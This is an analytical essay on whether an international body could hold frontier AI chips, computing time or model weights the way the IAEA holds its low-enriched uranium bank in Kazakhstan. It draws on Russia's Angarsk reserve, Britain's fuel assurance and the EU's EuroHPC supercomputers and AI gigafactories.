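# International custody of frontier AI compute and model weights, compared with nuclear fuel banks

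## What a fuel bank does, and what an AI bank would hold

Under international custody, an international body holds a resource itself, so nobody can use or move it without that body's consent. Under inspection, which is more common, governments or companies keep the resource and an outside body checks what they do with it. Custody attracts interest when a resource is both useful and dangerous. The standard example is uranium, which is used in power stations and, in a more enriched form, in bombs. A nuclear fuel bank is a reserve of reactor fuel material that states may buy from when their normal supply is cut off for political reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear material, owns one in Kazakhstan.

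Could an international body similarly hold the computers or trained models behind frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date), instead of inspecting the companies and states that hold them? Nobody has set up such a body. The only evidence is the nuclear record and a few partial precedents in computing, and everything else is a proposal.

### Two reasons to hold uranium

The older reason is to take dangerous material out of national hands. In *Atoms for Peace*, US President Dwight Eisenhower (1953) proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would guard it as a "bank" and allocate it to peaceful uses such as electricity. He thought this could begin without the mutual suspicions that a worldwide inspection system would provoke.

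Donors can no longer use the material in such a bank for weapons, so the scheme was a small measure of disarmament as well as a form of aid. But it depended on donors, and under the Statute of the IAEA, the treaty that created the agency, members contribute only as much as "they deem advisable". Tariq Rauf (2015), writing in *Arms Control Today*, dates the first concrete steps towards Eisenhower's vision to 2010 and 2011, more than half a century after the speech.

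By then the main reason had changed. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), in which a few per cent of the uranium is the isotope U-235. A plant that can enrich uranium to that level can also enrich it to weapons grade, so each new national enrichment plant brings one more state closer to a bomb. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for assured supplies of reactor fuel, in the hope that fewer states would build their own enrichment plants. The idea is that a state that trusts its supply has one less reason to enrich. According to Rauf, some twelve proposals followed within four years. No state has to give up a right. When the IAEA's board approved the bank, the board and the member states stressed that the bank would not limit any state's choices about its own fuel.

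Nuclear fuel banks have been proposed for two different purposes. Eisenhower wanted to take material away from states that had it, while ElBaradei wanted to guarantee a supply to those that didn't. An AI bank could likewise hold models to prevent any company or government from running them unsupervised, or to guarantee access for countries without a frontier developer. A design that serves the first purpose well may do nothing for the second.

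### Title, possession, control and supply

The word "custody" also conflates four things that different parties can hold. Title is ownership. Physical possession means keeping the thing in one's own building, under one's own guards. Control over use is the power to decide who may use it and for what. A duty to supply is an obligation to give it to another party, or let them use it, when they meet agreed conditions.

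Under the IAEA's Statute, different parties can hold control, possession and title. A member may offer material to the agency and go on storing it at home, but must then deliver it without delay to whichever other member the agency names, so the agency controls the material without possessing it. The English text of the Statute printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), also requires the agency to return certain deposited material promptly to the member concerned, so the agency possesses that material without holding title to it. The agency must guard material in its own depots against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure, and spread the stock so that no single country or region holds a large share. The Board of Governors decides how the material is used, and a donor cannot reserve its contribution for a project it favours.

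The fuel bank in Kazakhstan has some of these powers in full and others in part. The IAEA owns the uranium. Possession is mixed. The IAEA describes the stock as under its own control, but Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security at the site, and a host government could presumably obstruct a shipment whoever owns the cylinders. Control over use is strong and lasts beyond the sale, since a buyer may not enrich the fuel further or re-export it without the agency's agreement. The duty to supply is conditional, because the Director General determines whether a request qualifies (IAEA fact sheet, 2017).

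Rauf recounts that, before the IAEA had bought any uranium for the bank, some supplier states wanted it to seek their consent whenever it passed their material on to a member state. The IAEA's secretariat objected because the bank could not guarantee supply if it needed a supplier's consent for each delivery, even of uranium it owned. An AI developer that licensed a model to an international body but kept a veto over who could use it would put that body in the same position.

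### How developers make frontier AI

A frontier model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple processing nodes. Each connection between nodes has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one node affects the next. In training, the developer feeds the network an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run or alter the model.

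The arithmetic takes place on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). "Compute" usually means these chips and the data centres that power and connect them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A later stage, fine-tuning, adapts the model to particular tasks with far less compute. Regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

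Inference is running the finished model for a user. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training needed, but a popular model produces a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) judged that inference already used most AI compute. The compute needed per answer has also grown, because newer "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they reply. A state that obtained a frontier model's weights but had few chips could therefore serve only a few of its people.

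Developers let others use a model in two main ways. With API access, users send requests over a network and the weights stay with the provider. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) stresses that using a model in either way is different from being able to train one. Few countries can train at the frontier. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 30 countries hosted public cloud regions with GPUs, and figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, showing about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and roughly 15% in China.

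Enrichment is similarly concentrated. When Rauf wrote, commercial enrichment took place in China, France, Russia and the United States and at the European company Urenco, while 30 countries generated nuclear power. When a few suppliers serve many customers, the customers have reason to ask what happens if a supplier turns them away.

### Training compared with enrichment

Sastry and colleagues use a diagram to compare nuclear technology and AI step by step. Miners turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment turns yellowcake into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Each step is slow, expensive and difficult, which gives an outside body a chance to monitor it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*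 (2025) reuses the diagram to support a proposed international AI agency and an agreement on chips.

AI looks easier to control than uranium in one respect. Sastry and colleagues cite figures of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that nuclear exporters jointly control, whereas a single company performs some steps in making advanced chips. But chips give off no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them the way they detect nuclear material.

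In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues qualify the analogy. Uranium is the material that enrichment processes, whereas chips process data during training. An individual chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

A fuel bank holds enriched uranium but no centrifuges. If chips are like centrifuges, an international stock of chips corresponds to an internationally run enrichment plant, and giving states access to a plant is much more sensitive than giving them access to fuel. A store of finished models would be closer to a fuel bank.

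Model weights are only loosely comparable to reactor fuel. A reactor uses up its fuel, but running a model does not use up its weights. A buyer of low-enriched uranium would need an enrichment plant to turn it into weapons material, whereas a buyer of weights can change a model's behaviour with a small amount of further training. Sastry and colleagues call it a significant limitation of the comparison that releasing weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Published information about bomb design has often not been enough to build a bomb, because the material is still missing, but published weights would let a person with moderate expertise skip the training run.

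Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover the early development of a transformative technology, security strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz also collects familiar objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is largely software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima.

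Hatz accepts these differences but still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right for fuel banks, because a design copied from them is most likely to fail where chips and weights behave differently from uranium.

### What could go into the bank

There are four candidates for deposit: chips, running capacity, weights, and a right to use a model.

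Chips are the most like a conventional deposit, because an international body can own them, count them and lock them up. But chips stored in a warehouse are of no use, so in practice the body would have to operate a data centre, with a power supply and a host country. The body could avoid buying chips by holding running capacity instead, which is a claim on a certain number of hours in data centres that others own. It would pass those hours on to states or researchers, but could not save unused hours for later. With either deposit, the body must also decide what users may run, because the same machines can serve a hospital's research project or train a dangerous model.

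Model weights are easy to store but hard to hold exclusively. A government that deposits uranium has less of it afterwards, whereas a developer that deposits weights still has them unless it destroys every other copy, which an outsider would struggle to confirm. Depositing weights could therefore help assure supply while doing little for the older aim of taking material out of national or private control. Nobody could use the deposited weights unless the bank or the recipient also had chips.

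A right to use a model is the most limited of the four. The body, or the member state, holds a contract for API access, while the provider keeps both title to the weights and possession of them, so nothing dangerous has to move. But the state then depends on the company's servers, and either the company or the government with authority over it could end the service. Gomes similarly argues that cheap commercial access in general replaces dependence on hardware with dependence on a platform.

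### Four tests

Whatever the deposit, four questions decide how much of the fuel-bank idea carries over.

1. **Does the deposit keep its value?** LEU does not deteriorate, and Rauf notes that it can sit safely in its cylinders for many years. AI dates quickly. Gomes quotes Stanford's 2025 AI Index for a fall of about 30% a year in hardware costs, and for a more than 280-fold fall, between November 2022 and October 2024, in the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. A bank stocked once and then left alone would soon hold something that few states wanted.

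2. **Can anyone copy it?** Nuclear safeguards rest largely on accounting: inspectors compare the records with the stock, and missing material shows up as a gap. A thief who copies weights leaves the original where it was, and the inventory still balances.

3. **Who controls its use?** The answer may be the international body, the host government, the developer, or whoever operates the servers. There is a real conflict here. A state that receives the weights outright has secure access, and the supplier loses most of its control. If the supplier keeps the weights and sells access, it keeps control, including the ability to cut the state off.

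4. **Does access change what states build?** An assured fuel supply succeeds when enrichment plants stay unbuilt, which is hard to observe, since a state that never enriches may never have meant to. For AI there is a specific reason for doubt. Gomes argues that a country which can run a foreign model cheaply has still not acquired the ability to train one, or to adapt it to its own language and institutions. If that ability is what a government is after, access to somebody else's model will not satisfy it, however firm the guarantee.

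## The IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The bank in Kazakhstan is a warehouse of about 900 square metres at a metallurgical plant in the eastern city of Oskemen. It holds 60 steel cylinders of low-enriched uranium. Thirteen years passed between the first offer of money and the last delivery. Enriched uranium was on sale throughout, so most of that time was spent on political and legal matters.

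### From the first offer to a full warehouse

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a uranium reserve that the agency would own. Holgate, then an NTI vice president, set out two conditions in a speech in Vienna, *New Framework for the Utilization of Nuclear Energy in the 21st Century*. Within two years, the IAEA had to approve the reserve and member states had to contribute another $100 million or uranium of equal value. NTI let the agency and its members decide what the reserve would contain, where it would be and on what terms states could use it.

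According to NTI's history of the IAEA bank, Buffett wanted the matching money so that governments would do more than express support, and the time limit to put some pressure on them. But he extended the deadline by a year three times. The United States pledged about $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge, in March 2009, took the total past the target.

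Approval took longer, because some members suspected that the scheme would take away their right to enrich uranium. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the bank on 3 December 2010, with 28 in favour, none against, six abstaining and one absent.

Only Kazakhstan formally offered to host the bank. Negotiations took nearly three and a half years, which Rauf attributes to inexperience on both sides and to the IAEA's demands. Under the agreement of August 2015, Kazakhstan provides the building for one euro a year. The agreement runs for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless either party ends it, so Kazakhstan could in principle force the agency to move its uranium elsewhere.

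The bank opened on 29 August 2017 with no uranium, when the agency was only starting to invite bids (Guinnessy, 2017, *IAEA launches fuel bank for low-enriched uranium*). The French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders in October 2019, and the bank became operational. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, delivered the other 28 in December. The French consignment travelled by lorry, ship and train for more than four weeks (Jawerth, *Fully Stocked and Operational*).

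### The stock and its cost

The bank holds 90 tonnes, in cylinders of about 1.5 tonnes each. The total is enough for one full core of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, or for three reloads, since operators replace only part of the core at a time. About 63 tonnes are enriched to 4.95% and 27 tonnes to 1.6%, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025).

The stock is deliberately small because the IAEA's members insisted that the bank not distort the commercial market. Rauf puts that market at more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank holds less than 1% of annual supply. It could supply a country with one or two reactors during a cut-off, but it would be little help to a country with twenty, and it would soon run out if several countries were cut off at once.

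The uranium cost the agency about €55 million. In 2015, Rauf expected the whole purchase, including cylinders and transport, to cost at least $130 million. Upkeep is also cheap. The bank's fund spent about €0.7 million in 2024, and Jawerth reports that the donors' money was meant to cover operating costs until 2036.

By the end of 2024 the market price of enriched uranium was more than five times what the agency had paid, so replacing the stock would have cost almost €300 million. If hardware costs fell by 30% a year, chips bought for €55 million in 2019 could have been replaced for about €9 million five years later.

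### How a state would withdraw uranium

A state can request uranium from the bank only if a power station has lost its supply. The IAEA requires that "exceptional circumstances" have affected the availability or transfer of the uranium, and that the state cannot get any from the market, from another government or by other means. The criteria do not list which circumstances count. The founders had in mind a supplier government that blocks exports for political reasons. A price dispute presumably would not qualify, since the state could still get uranium by paying more.

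The state must also be in good standing with the agency's inspectors:

- It needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA accounts for and inspects all the nuclear material in the country.
- The agency's most recent Safeguards Implementation Report must have concluded that the state diverted no declared material.
- The Board must have no safeguards issue concerning that state under consideration.

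As Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out, an earlier draft of the rules for buyers required safeguards only on the supplied uranium, which would have made the nuclear-weapon states and countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) eligible. The Board tightened that rule, but Harvey notes in *From Theory to Reality* that buyers still need not have signed the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Holgate had thought such a condition possible.

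The Director General decides whether the request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. In 2006 Holgate had also suggested a Board decision or a panel of arbitrators, because she expected access to be among the most sensitive questions and wanted the judgement to be free of politics. Because one official applies written criteria, the buyer does not face a vote on each sale.

The Board still has indirect influence, because an unresolved safeguards issue disqualifies a buyer. Harvey sees some protection here, since a majority of the Board could dismiss a spurious accusation, but a majority could also keep one open. A government on bad terms with the big suppliers is the most likely to lose its fuel supply and may well be the most likely to have a safeguards dispute before the Board, so the bank's guarantee is weakest for that government.

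An AI bank that copied these rules would need an equivalent of the Safeguards Implementation Report, but no international body issues comparable findings about states' use of AI.

Once the request is approved, the buyer signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking. Nuclear Engineering International describes this as the market price at the time of supply, which the agency then spends on replacement uranium. Holgate had suggested charging the price in the contract that the supplier had failed to honour. That would have protected the buyer from a price rise, but member states might have had to make up the difference. Under the rule the Board adopted, the buyer bears any price rise, so the bank protects a state against a loss of supply but not against expensive fuel.

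The supply agreement also requires the buyer to use the uranium only for the power station that lost its supply, and makes the buyer liable for any nuclear accident once the material leaves the bank. Rauf considers the conditions as a whole stricter than any national export control.

Staff at the plant then prepare the cylinders, which leave by train. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency has signed transit agreements with Russia and China, both of which enrich uranium commercially. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, has promised to let the agency's cargo through without interference. Holgate had argued that a credible back-up would have to be outside the main supplier countries. Kazakhstan meets that condition, but the rail routes out of it run through two main suppliers, Russia and China.

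The bank supplies cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, a compound that another plant must convert and make into fuel for the particular reactor. The IAEA does not provide that service, so a state that had also lost access to fabrication could not use the uranium to run its power station. Meanwhile, the agency has to buy replacement stock. The first purchase took about two years from tender to delivery, and the bank could be short for a similar period after a large withdrawal.

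No state appears to have gone through this procedure. The audited accounts value the stock at €55.055 million at the end of both 2023 and 2024, and list 60 cylinders, the number delivered in 2019. Because the IAEA values the uranium at what it paid, a withdrawal followed by restocking at newer prices would have changed the figure. The evidence for 2026 is weaker. *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* ("Safety beyond doubt"), a Kazakh newspaper report from January (Vologodskaya, 2026), still lists 60 cylinders in the warehouse, and the IAEA's description of the bank still gives its stock as 90 tonnes and mentions no withdrawal.

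### Why uranium suits a bank

Uranium stores well, but inspectors must certify every five years that its cylinders are still fit for transport. Certification used to require emptying each cylinder and testing it with water under pressure. Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which operates the warehouse, describes a newer method that checks the welds with ultrasound while the uranium stays inside. Specialists tested 24 cylinders this way in 2023 and the other 36 in 2024.

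Uranium at a given enrichment is much the same wherever it comes from, and most of the world's reactors can use it. Finished fuel assemblies differ between reactor designs, so a bank of those would have needed a separate stock for each design. The IAEA therefore stores uranium at the last stage where one product suits nearly every customer. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably a general model before anyone fine-tunes it for a particular job.

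A reactor uses up its fuel, so a state that is still cut off after a few years has to apply again, and the agency can then review its conduct. A state that received a copy of a model's weights would have no reason to apply again until it wanted a newer model, so the bank would have no chance to review its conduct before then.

Uranium can be counted, too, and the accounting behind safeguards comes down to one sum for each period:

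*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose the warehouse starts the year with 60 cylinders of 1,500 kg each, or 90,000 kg. During the year the agency ships 20 cylinders (30,000 kg) and receives 10 new ones (15,000 kg), so 75,000 kg should remain. If inspectors find 49 cylinders, weighing 73,500 kg, the sum is 90,000 + 15,000 − 30,000 − 73,500 = 1,500 kg, which means one cylinder is missing.

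Now suppose all 50 cylinders are there, but the scales give a total of 74,990 kg, which is 10 kg less than expected. Inspectors have to decide whether ordinary measurement error could explain the gap. If the combined error is typically 15 kg, a gap of 10 kg is no evidence of theft. Small gaps like this are routine in an enrichment plant, where uranium moves through pipes as a gas, and someone has to judge them. A warehouse of sealed cylinders is much easier to check because inspectors can mostly count the cylinders and examine the seals.

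Inspection depends on inspectors being able to get in. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA told its Board that the agency had been unable to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium since military attacks on the country's nuclear sites a year earlier (IAEA 2026). Custody has an advantage over inspection here, as long as the host government cooperates. The agency leases the building in Oskemen, and Rauf notes that even the plant's technical staff need the agency's permission to enter, except in an emergency.

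RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal* reported that same month that Kazakhstan had been mentioned as a possible third-party custodian of Iran's stockpile. However, according to specialists cited in Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* ("The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan"), the bank has no legal basis for accepting highly enriched uranium, and such a deal would need its own legal framework, purpose-built facilities and new funding. The kind of bank Eisenhower proposed would therefore require an arrangement separate from the existing one.

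### Russia's reserve and Britain's promise

An international body can also back a guarantee of supply without owning any uranium. Russia's reserve near the Siberian city of Angarsk became operational in December 2010, nine years before the bank in Kazakhstan. According to Harvey, it holds 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to 2–4.95%. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of hexafluoride's weight, so the reserve contains roughly 80 tonnes of uranium, slightly less than the 90 tonnes in the IAEA's accounts.

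Russia owns the Angarsk stock, stores it and pays for it. If a state loses its supply for non-commercial reasons, the IAEA's Director General decides whether the state qualifies and, if so, asks Russia to release the material. Russia transfers the uranium to the IAEA, which passes it to the state at the market price. The safeguards conditions are similar to those of the bank in Kazakhstan, although the Carnegie Endowment notes that Russia restricted its reserve to states without nuclear weapons.

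On paper, the IAEA controls the use of both the Kazakhstan and Angarsk stocks. In practice, only the Angarsk stock requires a supplier government to hand over its own property, possibly at a time that does not suit it. Russia agreed in advance to let the agency transfer the uranium, so refusing would break that agreement, but the cylinders would still be in Russia.

The United Kingdom's Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which the Board approved in March 2011, involves no stock. Enrichment companies need export licences, and a government can cut off a customer by refusing one. Under the Assurance, a supplier government promises in a binding agreement to grant the licences if the IAEA certifies that the customer belongs to the NPT and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, that the IAEA has found no diversion of declared material, and that no safeguards issue is before the Board.

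This costs almost nothing and can cover far more fuel than a warehouse, because commercial plants keep supplying as normal, but the promise is also easier to break. Harvey says no court would penalise a supplier that went back on its word. He argues that the IAEA's certificate still matters, since a government that refused a licence after the agency had cleared the customer could be accused of acting purely for political reasons. It is hard to say how much that would deter a government in a serious dispute.

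A promise of this kind would be by far the easiest of the three to copy for AI, because it needs only a commitment from the government with authority over the developer, with no data centre or copy of the weights. But it would leave the customer relying on that government.

### Has the bank stopped anyone enriching?

Sam Nunn, the former US senator who co-chaired NTI, told Guinnessy he hoped the bank would "encourage countries to avoid going into the fuel-enrichment business". Many developing countries had seen this aim as a threat. At the 2010 conference to review the NPT, the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 countries, rejected in principle any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear activities by calling them sensitive. Its members held 14 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board.

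NTI's original version gave them some reason to worry. Holgate had described a reserve for nations that relied on foreign suppliers and "therefore have no indigenous enrichment facilities". The IAEA did not adopt that limit, and its secretariat confirmed this to members in writing in January 2010. Hamad Alkaabi, the UAE's ambassador to the agency, thought the earlier proposals had still left some mistrust.

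The concession helped to get the bank approved, and it lets a state buy from the bank while building an enrichment plant. Harvey defends the bargain, arguing that the bank is meant to reassure as many states as possible and that stricter terms would have antagonised the governments it was supposed to win over. But he admits that a state that wants enrichment for prestige, or to keep open the option of a weapon, "will remain unconstrained".

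Russia's International Uranium Enrichment Center, also at Angarsk, sets a stricter condition by serving only states that do not enrich uranium themselves. The center is a company in which other countries can buy shares, and shareholders receive preferential treatment and dividends. When Harvey wrote, shortly after the Board's approvals, it had Kazakh and Ukrainian shareholders alongside Rosatom, and Armenia was preparing to join. Excluding states that enrich seems workable among a few willing partners, but the IAEA's Board would probably not have approved it.

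We can learn little about the bank itself from what states have done since. The United Arab Emirates has ruled out enrichment, but its ambassador said it donated to the bank because the idea fitted its nuclear policy, which suggests the policy came first. Iran kept enriching after the bank opened and had accumulated more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium by June 2025, according to the IAEA.

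The bank's full warehouse doesn't show whether it has discouraged states from enriching uranium. NTI reasonably said from the start that the bank might never have a customer and that this would be fine, because a state that felt secure enough not to enrich could buy all its fuel on the market. But all 60 cylinders would still be in Oskemen whether the bank had persuaded ten governments to give up enrichment plans or none. Most states already had good reasons not to enrich before the bank existed, since enrichment is expensive and technically difficult and the commercial market has generally worked well. A government's own record of dropping an enrichment plan because it trusted the bank would be better evidence.

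Kazakhstan hosts the bank but also wants a national uranium reserve large enough to supply its planned nuclear power stations for more than 100 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan aims for 100-year uranium reserve* (2026). The head of its atomic energy agency said that the reserve would be only for domestic use and might include low-enriched uranium, as Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* reports. The plan is a small piece of evidence that governments treat an international guarantee as a supplement to their own supplies, even when they helped to set it up. It does not show that the bank has failed at its main purpose, since storing uranium is much less worrying than enriching it.

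## EuroHPC: supercomputers owned by a group of states

No international body holds a reserve of AI chips. The closest working example is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg through which states buy supercomputers together and share time on them. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) lists EuroHPC's governing members as the European Commission, 36 participating states and three private members.

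EuroHPC's members pool money because the largest supercomputers are so expensive, and they want to use their machines every day. The founders of the uranium bank in Kazakhstan, by contrast, would be content if nobody ever needed its uranium. But EuroHPC's members have had to agree on who pays, who owns the hardware, who looks after it and who gets to use it, and an AI bank would have to settle the same points.

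### Who pays, who owns and who gets the time

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) sets the terms according to the kind of machine. A "high-end" supercomputer performs at least 10^18 operations a second (one exaflop). A mid-range machine is up to ten times slower. An industrial-grade machine serves companies that need stricter confidentiality.

| Machine | Most the EU will pay | Owner | EU's share of computing time | Earliest transfer of ownership |
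|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | 50% of purchase and running costs | EuroHPC | Up to 50% | Five years after the acceptance test |
| Mid-range | 35% of purchase and running costs | EuroHPC and the host state or states | Up to 35% | When fully depreciated |
| Industrial-grade | 35% of purchase cost | EuroHPC, alone or with private partners | Up to 35% | Four years after the acceptance test |

For high-end and mid-range machines, the host state pays the rest, alone or with other states in a consortium. The EU's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost. If it pays half, it gets half the hours, and the states that paid the other half divide the remaining hours. Only the EU and the paying states vote on buying and operating a machine.

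A country that pays nothing towards a machine gets no hours of its own, but its researchers can apply for some of the EU's. EuroHPC allocates these mainly through open calls and peer review. Applicants from any EU member state or associated country are eligible, and access is free for public users. The Governing Board can also admit users from other countries, or an international organisation, if that suits the EU's interests. The host state does not have to open its own hours to applicants from other countries.

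EuroHPC selects a host, usually a national computing centre, to run each machine, and signs a hosting agreement before it buys anything. The host provides the building, the connections and the operating staff. It must have auditors check the running costs and the hours users receive, and report to the Governing Board by 31 January each year. The host must be in an EU member state, and a country that already has a large EuroHPC machine must normally wait five years before competing for the next generation. The IAEA's Statute is similarly meant to spread nuclear material between countries.

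EuroHPC owns a high-end machine, the host has possession of it, and the funders divide control over its use. The Court of Justice of the European Union has jurisdiction over disputes about the agreement, so a host that broke it could be taken to court there. Probably no court would have that much authority over the host of a worldwide AI bank.

After five years, the rules let the Governing Board transfer a high-end machine to the host, sell it to someone else or scrap it. A host that takes it over pays EuroHPC its remaining value. If nobody wants it, EuroHPC and the host split the cost of scrapping it. The uranium bank has no equivalent rules, because the IAEA expects its uranium to remain useful indefinitely.

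### JUPITER, from purchase to retirement

JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, is the first EuroHPC machine to reach one exaflop. According to a timeline from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre (2025), which operates the machine, EuroHPC chose the host site in June 2022, invited bids in January 2023 and signed the contract that October. The data centre followed in September 2024, and JUPITER reached one exaflop in November 2025, almost three and a half years after EuroHPC chose the site.

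EuroHPC handled the purchase of JUPITER and the host handled the site, as Helmholtz's *One Step Closer to Exascale* (2022) described when the two signed their agreement. The budget for buying, delivering, installing and maintaining the machine was €273 million, according to EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023). EuroHPC owns the whole machine, although it paid only half of this budget. The German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter.

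Helmholtz's *Europe’s Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks* (2023) put the total cost at €500 million, including an expected six years of operation. If that includes the €273 million purchase price, running the machine for six years would cost about €227 million, nearly as much as buying it. That is about €38 million a year, presumably for electricity, staff and other running costs, and far more than the uranium bank's upkeep.

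Electricity probably takes the largest part. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*, an entry in the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, gives a power draw of 15.8 megawatts. A full year at that level would use about 138 gigawatt-hours and cost roughly €21 million at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would leave some €17 million a year for the host's staff and everything else. A presentation published by ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, gives the site's modular data centre a capacity of 37.5 megawatts, so the site has room to grow.

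JUPITER contains about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 superchips, each combining a GPU with a conventional processor. EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025) rates it at up to 80 exaflops for the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. That figure applies only when the chips can skip many zeros in the data. The peak for ordinary training would be about half that, or 40 exaflops, and a training job that used 40% of this peak would run at about 16 exaflops.

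At that speed JUPITER could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about two weeks, if that training took 2×10^25 FLOP, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates. The same paper considers a run 10,000 times larger possible by 2030. That run would take JUPITER about 400 years. The data centre for it would draw around 5 gigawatts, more than 300 times as much power as JUPITER.

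EuroHPC has limited power to upgrade its supercomputers. The 2021 rules allow only one upgrade per machine, at a cost of no more than 30% of the original price, and the host must apply between one and three years after being selected. The deadline for JUPITER's host passed in June 2025, three months before the machine's inauguration. A 2024 amendment gave EuroHPC a separate power to upgrade machines that serve as AI factories.

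JUPITER is planned to operate for six years. The host could take it over after five years at the earliest, which would leave the host only about one year of planned operation.

EuroHPC seems to work as a way to share research computing. An interim evaluation quoted in a Council of the European Union document found it "particularly effective" at building its infrastructure and giving researchers, industry and the public sector access. But those users can wait for the next call for applications, so the finding is little evidence of how EuroHPC would cope with a state that had suddenly lost its supply of compute.

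### AI factories and gigafactories

In 2024 the EU widened EuroHPC's task to include AI factories, which combine supercomputers suited to AI with data, training and staff who help companies and researchers use them. EuroHPC oversaw 13 AI factories in September 2025, including one built around JUPITER. Duczmal, who chaired its Governing Board, put total investment in supercomputers and AI factories at around €10 billion for 2021–2027.

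The largest AI factories will have about 25,000 advanced processors each. In a July 2025 proposal, the European Commission judged this enough only for mid-range models. It therefore wanted a larger class of facility, the AI gigafactory, which could develop very large models and run them for many users.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) gave EuroHPC the legal basis for gigafactories and took effect on 20 January 2026. Its preamble estimates that the next frontier models will need roughly 75,000 to 100,000 processors, at least three to four times as many as the most powerful AI factories have. The regulation also raised the EU's maximum contribution to EuroHPC as a whole from about €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion. Digital Watch's *EU advances ambitious gigafactory programme for AI leadership* reported that the EU expected up to five gigafactories.

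Gigafactories are financed very differently from JUPITER. The EU pays at most 17% of the investment in a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and one or more states must contribute at least as much. A consortium, which may include the chip supplier, pays the rest and all the running costs. If the EU pays its maximum and the states only match it, private and other partners provide 66% of the investment.

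EuroHPC owns only the part of the hardware that the EU paid for, for at least five years from the start of operations. It can instead own nothing and promise to buy computing time of equal value. The EU's share of computing time is again proportional to its funding, so it would get at most about one hour in six, compared with one in two on JUPITER.

To compensate, the regulation gives the public funders some vetoes. A body made up of the Commission and the paying states must approve any change in ultimate ownership that affects their interests, the removal of critical equipment from the EU, any significant change of purpose, and access agreements with non-EU organisations that raise security concerns. The consortium otherwise manages the site.

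EuroHPC could own all of a research supercomputer. At the scale of frontier training, European governments settled for a small minority share of each gigafactory and a set of vetoes, even though they are wealthy and want the gigafactories partly for independence. Cost could constrain an AI bank in the same way, and an international body with less money would probably have to accept weaker control.

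### What $150 million of chips would be worth

The founders of the uranium bank set out to raise $150 million. The same sum would buy an AI bank about 4,800 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of JUPITER's generation, at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16, leaving nothing for a building or electricity. Running the chips would take a bit over 3 megawatts at JUPITER's power draw per chip.

A large buyer might get a lower price. JUPITER's €273 million works out at about €11,400 per superchip, including the rest of the machine. At that rate, $150 million would buy perhaps 12,000 superchips. A lower price would make the initial stock larger but would not slow its decline.

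If the compute used in frontier training also grows fivefold a year, the stock will shrink relative to the frontier to a fifth of its original size after one year and 1/25 after two. If 4,800 chips were 5% of what a frontier developer needed when the bank bought them, they would be 0.2% two years later. GPT-4's training run and the one projected for 2030 imply slower growth, about 3.7 times a year, but even at that rate the stock would fall to 1/14 of its original relative size in two years.

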